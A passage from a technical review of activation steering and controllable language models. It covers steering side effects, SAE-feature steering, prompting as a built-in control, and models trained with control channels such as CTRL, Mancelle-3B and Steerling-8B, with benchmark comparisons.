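AxBench's scores reflect a side effect only if it harms fluency or the answer to the instruction. To look for other changes, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, refusal and concision. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in three open models and kept the vectors that reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and a judge scored the responses on all 67 behaviours.

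Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors moved it by about 0.007. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects.

The side effects between two traits were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made responses disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The angle between two vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A small overlap with the refusal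 vector did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged. The projection that reduced unwanted changes in some face edits relies on the same angle, so it probably works less well in language models.

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text they learn a linear map $W$, which predicts how activations at the steered layer carry over to a layer four or five steps later. They also train a probe $r_j$ that reads behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering with $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

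$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j\rangle.$$

For the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right about the direction of the change in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. The forecast needs at most about 2,000 unsteered responses, compared with roughly 128,000 steered ones for the full measurement. It is less useful for judging the size of a change, since knowing which behaviours generally react most to steering was a better way to identify the largest effects. A developer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test, but would still need to run the tests.

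Steering with SAE features has side effects too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict them from easily computed statistics, such as how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature's effect was consistent across contexts and how many other features changed at a later layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer others, for the same size of effect, than those predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more consistent. In GPT-2-small, they disturbed fewer features and were more consistent. The predictions were weakest in Gemma-2-2B. The most informative statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each one. Duan counted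 changes in internal features, and it is unclear how many of these a reader would notice in the text.

Some features barely respond to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) looks for geometric signs of this in advance. It reports that in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the tested features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond within the range of strengths tried, even though the study had already discarded features with almost no influence on the output. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that output features are common in late layers, perhaps because the two studies measure a response differently.

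*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice. Its results suggest adding related features, because SAEs often split one concept across several features.

A developer also has to decide how much general ability to give up. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) limited how far benchmark scores could fall when steering four models on seven behaviours. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the steering settings kept both their effect on the behaviour and the model's abilities on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to five points added little. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the limited benchmarks didn't measure.

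### Is prompting a built-in control?

Prompting needs no access to the activations, and it easily outperformed the other methods on AxBench. But the Gemma models tested had gone through instruction training, in which developers train a model on requests paired with suitable responses. The description of the wanted output is an input during this training, much as a galaxy's size is in a conditional image generator. In that sense, prompting is a built-in control, and AxBench compares it with controls added later. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly say that prompting is hard to match because the model learned to respond to prompts.

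Some of the evidence fits this view. Bhalla and colleagues could not include prompting for GPT-2-small because it had no instruction training. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE steering hardly changed.

Unlike ordinary conditioning, however, prompting did not require anyone to label training texts with AxBench's 500 concepts. The model learned to follow descriptions in general, so users are not limited to a fixed list of properties, which is the main drawback of conditioning. But they cannot set a property's strength on a calibrated scale, and other text in the prompt can override the request. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, as one reason to want steering.

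AxBench's comparison is fair for someone choosing a method today, because the instruction training is already done and requires nothing more from the user. It is much weaker evidence about whether to create a control during or after training, because prompting benefits from a large amount of supervised training that the SAE never had.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to control the type of question that models wrote about a debate topic, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method records how often each SAE feature is active in example questions of the wanted type. It then adds features to the steering vector one at a time, choosing the one expected to bring the model's feature activation rates closest to those in the examples. On Gemma-2-9B, the best steered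 version did better than a prompt for five of the seven types. For questions about scope, 92.5% of the steered outputs were of the right type, compared with 25.5% of the prompted ones. Prompting did better for questions about criteria, by 97.5% to 80.0%, and slightly better for questions about consequences.

Steering had some advantages in this test. It used at least 10,000 example questions per type, and Morise reports only the best steering result from several strengths and settings. The model that judged the outputs had also filtered those examples, so the steering vectors may reflect that model's criteria for a question about scope. A prompt containing a few of the same examples would have been a stronger baseline.

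## Language models trained with a control channel

An instruction in a prompt enters the model in the same stream of tokens as the rest of the text, which can override it. Developers can try to prevent this by pretraining the model with a separate input for the desired property, much like the size and brightness inputs to the galaxy generators.

### Control codes and preference labels

An early example is *CTRL* (2019), a language model whose training texts each began with a control code $c$, such as a label for reviews. The model learned to predict every token from the code and the text so far:

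$$p(x|c) = \prod_i p(x_i\,|\,x_{<i},\,c).$$

A user who starts a prompt with the code for reviews gets a review. Many of the codes came from information that already came with the text, such as its web address or the Reddit forum it appeared in, which saved a good deal of labelling.

CTRL had about 50 codes, which did not cover every control a user might need. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared CTRL with a post hoc method on seven topics, and CTRL had no matching code for two of them, military and space. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) objects that new controls require a new dataset and expensive training, in CTRL's case on 140 GB of text. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), An, Park and colleagues propose their own post hoc method. They grant that codes learned in training give strong and stable control, but point out that the control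 stays tied to one model.

Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to alignment in 2023. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Korbak's team marked segments of the pretraining text as good or bad and trained the model with these marks as inputs. This reduced undesirable output and preserved performance on other tasks, but it gives the user only one binary control.

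Castillo and colleagues explain the attraction of a separate input with a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source $f$ from the text so far:

$$p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}) = \sum_f p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}, f)\;p(f\,|\,x_{<t}).$$

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.01 in Wikipedia text and 0.20 in Reddit text. If the text so far has a 10% chance of being from Reddit, the model gives the word a probability of $0.9\times0.01 + 0.1\times0.20 = 0.029$. If a few chatty sentences raise that chance to 90%, the word's probability rises to 0.181. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's style. If the user instead sets $f$ to Wikipedia, the probability is 0.01 in both cases.

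### Mancelle-3B

In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues released Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and 844 control units. They did not choose the units by hand, because a developer who later needs a property missing from a hand-picked list has to start training again. They took them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a different language model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. The procedure has five steps:

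1. Divide 54 billion tokens of web text into segments of about 256 tokens. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, splice in a continuation from elsewhere in the collection.
2. Run each segment by itself through Gemma and the SAE, and record the highest value that each of the 65,536 features reaches.
3. Drop features that are very rare, very common or, in the opinion of another language model, unclear. Group the remaining 16,261 by the similarity of their descriptions, and keep the groups that best cover the text. The result is 844 units, which stand for 7,208 features.
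4. For each segment, draw a random number of units to show the model. Some carry the mark "active" and others the mark "absent".
5. Train the model to predict the segment from the earlier text and these units.

A separate encoder processes the units and passes its output to every layer of the decoder, which produces the text. The decoder passes nothing back, so the text cannot alter the encoder's activations.

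The text can still influence the controls indirectly. When no user sets the units, the model predicts them from what it has written and feeds its predictions to the encoder. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone might manipulate these predictions through the text. At full steering strength, units set by the user replace the predictions, so the text can no longer influence the controls.

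Mancelle therefore combines the two routes. The control is built in during training, but the axes come from a post hoc search of another model, and any weakness in that search carries over. Given the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, an SAE trained with another random seed might have produced somewhat different units, although grouping similar features should reduce the problem. After training, the list of units is as fixed as CTRL's, but it is much longer, and a user can describe a missing concept by combining units.

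### Why the model learns to use the signal

A decoder can ignore an input if the same information reaches it another way, as the face editors that took the smile from the latent code showed. Castillo and colleagues describe the condition for avoiding this in terms of information. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ the signal, meaning the units shown to the model. The lowest average loss per segment is $H(Y|C,F)$ for a model that uses the signal and $H(Y|C)$ for a model that ignores it. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

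$$I(Y;F\,|\,C) = H(Y\,|\,C) - H(Y\,|\,C,F).$$

A control signal can lower a language model's best possible loss by the amount of information it adds about the next segment beyond what the context provides. Suppose the next segment is equally likely to be any of four passages, two about cooking and two about law. Without the signal, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A signal for cooking leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so it lowers the best possible loss by 1 bit. If the earlier text already shows that the passage is about cooking, the uncertainty is 1 bit with or without the signal, and the model gains nothing by using it.

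Training uses spliced documents because a continuation from an unrelated document is hard to predict from the context, which makes the control signal more useful. At these boundaries, the "absent" units are ones that would have been strongly active in the original continuation, so the model can use them to rule out what it would otherwise expect. In a comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, splicing improved steering by 12.2% at the strongest setting and left fluency unchanged.

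The reward applies to the signal as a whole, so if two units always appear together, the model can learn to use one and ignore the other without increasing the loss. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model uses every unit. The signal also doesn't improve the model's ordinary writing, because units that the model predicts for itself come from $C$ and add no information to it. They serve only to keep the channel in use so that a user can take it over.

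### Steering results

A user can set Mancelle's units by applying difference of means to the unit activity in labelled examples, or by starting from a one-sentence description and looking for units with similar descriptions.

Castillo and colleagues tested both on 100 AxBench concepts and reported the benchmark's three ratings separately, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge model is rather noisy. Its concept rating exactly matched a person's in 60% of 150 sampled responses, though two people agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

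The main comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. Every row shows the method at the strength that gave its highest concept rating.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from labelled examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, ordinary prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
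| Pythia, low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, linear probe | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| Pythia, finetuned on steered data, concept in the prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, finetuned on steered data, list of units in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ordinary prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Mancelle clearly steers more strongly than the post hoc methods on Pythia. Difference of means comes close only at a strength that destroys the text. Mancelle's lead in the concept rating over a prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had far more training, is within the noise, and Mancelle's responses are of lower quality.

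The two finetuned versions of Pythia are the most important comparisons for judging the built-in channel. Mancelle's own finetuning included about 361,000 synthetic conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini worked a random concept into each answer. The team finetuned Pythia on the same conversations, with the concept written into the prompt, and this version beat Mancelle on all three ratings. Castillo and colleagues object that the comparison favours this version because its prompts had the same form in training and testing, while Mancelle was trained with units extracted from a reply and tested with units computed from a concept. This objection is fair, but a developer could arrange the same match between training and use.

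The version of Pythia that receives a list of units is a closer comparison to Mancelle, because its prompt describes in words the four units that best fitted the concept. When Mancelle received units chosen by description alone, it scored 1.10 for the concept, 1.74 for the instruction and 0.83 for fluency. So steering through a pretrained channel was no stronger than putting similar information in the prompt.

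The control channel helps when other text works against the request. In one test, Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score with units from examples and 88% with units from a sentence. Pythia kept 85% after finetuning with the concept in the prompt, and a prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept 26%. In a harsher test, Mancelle kept 81%, while the two finetuned versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%. This protection covers only text; under interference with the activations themselves, Mancelle's control held up about as well as the post hoc methods' did.

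### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Because Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in pretraining data and architecture, the team ran a stricter test. They trained Mancelle-400M, with 412 million parameters, and an ordinary decoder, with 399 million, using the same source data and recipe. Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for the concept with units from labelled examples. The ordinary model scored 0.93 with a low-rank adapter and 0.76 with a prompt, and it followed instructions somewhat better than Mancelle-400M, with similar or better fluency. Difference of means scored 1.43 but again left almost no fluency.

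This is good evidence that the channel works better than post hoc control on an otherwise similar model. But the comparison leaves out the strongest alternative from the larger experiment, a model finetuned to follow a concept named in its prompt.

### What the unit descriptions are worth

Choosing units by description needs no examples, but it relies on accurate descriptions of what the units do. To check them, Castillo and colleagues compared the units chosen by description with those fitted to labelled examples. The directions given by the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, so on average they were almost at right angles. They then trained a small network on other concepts to correct the choice, which raised the similarity to 0.41. The corrected version is the one in the table.

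The low similarity probably makes the descriptions look worse than they are. Steering with the uncorrected choice still gave a concept rating of 1.10, compared with 1.14 after the correction. The cosine compares all 844 units, but the encoder receives only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones, which may be sensible even when the rest of the ranking is poor. Descriptions also failed to steer the model away from a concept. When the team described the concept's absence, the model moved towards the concept, and reversing the signs of the units worked better.

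The choice of test concepts may also help Mancelle. AxBench's concepts describe SAE features in Gemma-2, and Mancelle's units come from an SAE on Gemma-3. A concept that neither SAE represents well could be harder to control.

A high concept rating does not guarantee a useful answer. When a user asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and the units were set to loans and mortgages, Mancelle-3B described the beef as a high-risk trading asset with a favourable credit profile, which clearly contains the concept but is nonsense as an explanation.

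### Benchmark and labelling costs

On ChatCORE, an average over several benchmarks, Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 and the finetuned Pythia 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle-3B's lower score to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Repetition may be part of the cause, but the smaller models' scores suggest another. Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary 399-million-parameter model 0.221, although both trained on the same source data for the same number of steps. A 286-million-parameter model with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M and no encoder scored 0.213, so neither repetition nor a smaller decoder explains Mancelle-400M's low score.

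A mismatch between training and use might lower Mancelle-3B's benchmark scores. During training, the units describe the segment that actually follows, but on a benchmark the model must use its own predictions of them. With the true units supplied, its ChatCORE score rose from 0.317 to 0.349. An older version with different finetuning data reached 0.630 with the true units. The true units partly reveal the answer, so these scores are upper limits and don't show how much improving the predictions would help.

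Labelling also requires compute. Running Gemma and the SAE over the text took 5% to 10% of the compute budget, and repeating the data kept that share low. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain without repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining. A developer can reuse the labels for later models only if those models use the same units.

### Steerling-8B's concept library

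*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a much larger system that Guide Labs published in August 2026. The system adds the concept layer of Ismail and colleagues to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right.

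Its concepts come from text, unlike Mancelle's, which come from activations. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The team clustered the tags, removed incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, with about 80 for tone. A smaller model then assigned concepts to roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

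These are all pseudo-labels of uneven quality. On held-out passages, a language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the tags. People also rated the concept names, though for only 34 concepts. Given the words most characteristic of a concept, they scored the library's name at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50.

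### An additive concept layer

Steerling's concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that computes token probabilities. It splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

Here $k_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a direction that the model learns for it. The term $\hat u$ has the same form but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, so it serves as the unknown channel. The remainder is $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$. The final step is linear, so one can compute exactly how much each concept contributes to a token's score.

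Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ gives $\bar h = h$, so when the remainder is present, the layer passes on the activations unchanged and does not act as a bottleneck. To push information into the named concepts, training randomly drops the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, and sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. Removing the remainder altogether would have forced all the information through the concepts, but this hurt the model's abilities too much, so the team kept it.

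The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not where. Training therefore combines the predictions for the passage's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_t).$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is $1 - 0.9\times0.9\times0.2 = 0.84$. One clear occurrence is enough.

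Another penalty separates the named concepts from the unknown channel by reducing their covariance across tokens. In the earlier example with $e = (s,0)$ and $u = (0,s)$, the covariance is not zero, so this penalty detects the leak that the cosine penalty in the original concept layer misses. It can still miss nonlinear relationships, such as one between a variable and its square.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions after the second stage of training. This figure includes both named and unlabelled concepts, so the share from named concepts alone may be much smaller. For example, if the named concepts contribute 2 units to a token's score, the unlabelled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure is $8/9$, or 89%, but the named concepts supply only 22%.

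### Does the cost grow with the model?

To find out how the concept layer affects larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained many small ones over three orders of magnitude of compute. They used ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each kind they fitted a curve to the lowest loss attainable with compute $C$:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

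| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ without the layer | Exponent $\alpha$ with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

They conclude that the layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset for each kind of model and that its penalty does not grow with scale. Because the offset is in the exponent, the difference in quality changes with scale. According to these fits, ten times more compute lowers the loss of a left-to-right model by 12.9% without the layer and 14.9% with it, and the loss of a diffusion model by 11.5% without it and 15.3% with it. The gap between models with and without the layer therefore narrows over the tested range.

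This probably makes the concept layer look better than it is. The library has the same size in every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling's. As the team points out, this affects the smallest models most, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The fits support the claim that the performance penalty doesn't grow over this range, but they don't reliably predict its exact size at 8 billion parameters. Their best extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

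The paper's more surprising claim is that models become easier to interpret as they grow. One of its measures is concept alignment, which is based on the tokens that each concept's direction $K_i$ makes most likely. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name. Alignment rose with compute in both kinds of model, mainly because of the extra training text, even though the pretraining objective doesn't directly reward such a match. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted rating of 3.87 for Steerling, which scored 3.77.

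Steerling's alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and had fallen to 3.73 by the end. The separation between named and unlabelled concepts also got worse late in pretraining, then partly recovered in the second stage. Its final penalty of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, which the paper counts as a success. But a second forecast, which used model size and the amount of text separately and fitted the small models better, had predicted 0.62.

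### Benchmark results

Guide Labs developed Steerling and also ran these evaluations, as Castillo's team did for Mancelle. The choice of comparisons therefore deserves some attention.

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap was wider after instruction training, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks and five of the same competitors averaging 45.4%.

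These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. For example, Steerling's pretraining text contained little mathematics or code, and a training schedule that hid too many tokens damaged its general knowledge. A second stage of training on 150 billion tokens repaired much of this. A fairer test would compare Steerling with a model of the same size, trained the same way but without the layer.

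### Steering had to be trained separately

Users steer Steerling by adding a concept's direction $K_c$ to the activations in the later layers, before the concept layer. This works like an ordinary steering vector, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters. A shift of the same size affects the output more for some concepts than for others, so the software adjusts the strength until the largest change in any token's score reaches a fixed target.

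Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it makes related tokens less likely, but it also promotes tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic publishing, these included "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore also lower the scores of the related tokens directly, without changing the scores of other tokens at that step.

After pretraining, steering worked poorly. About a third of the tested concepts, especially the rarer ones, never became active in the concept layer at any steering strength. The team attributes this to training, during which the model never encountered an added concept direction. It had learned to recognise concepts and use them in its predictions, but not to respond to concepts added from outside.

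The second stage of training therefore included four short phases of steering practice, with labels that showed which tokens expressed a concept. The software added the concept's direction at those tokens, and training rewarded the model when its concept layer recognised the added concept and when its output gave more probability to words characteristic of that concept. The second reward favours keywords, so the model may learn to use a concept's vocabulary without writing much about the concept.

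The test used 72 random concepts. A language model rated the concept's presence and the quality of the text from 0 to 2. It did not separately rate how well the text followed instructions, so the scores are not comparable with AxBench's or Mancelle's.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
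| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Some of the improvement came from further training alone. In a shorter trial on 10 billion tokens, further training without the steering practice raised the harmonic mean to 1.088, and adding the practice raised it to 1.189. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same, so the practice did not seem to reduce the model's general ability.

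The harmonic means in the table come from average ratings, which can hide failures. If one response scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither response is useful. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each response before averaging, the final steered model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

Even on the more generous measure, steering through the trained concept layer scored only about as well as a plain prompt. Its outputs expressed more of the concept but were lower in quality. The prompt's score also came from the pretrained model, before the second stage improved its general abilities.
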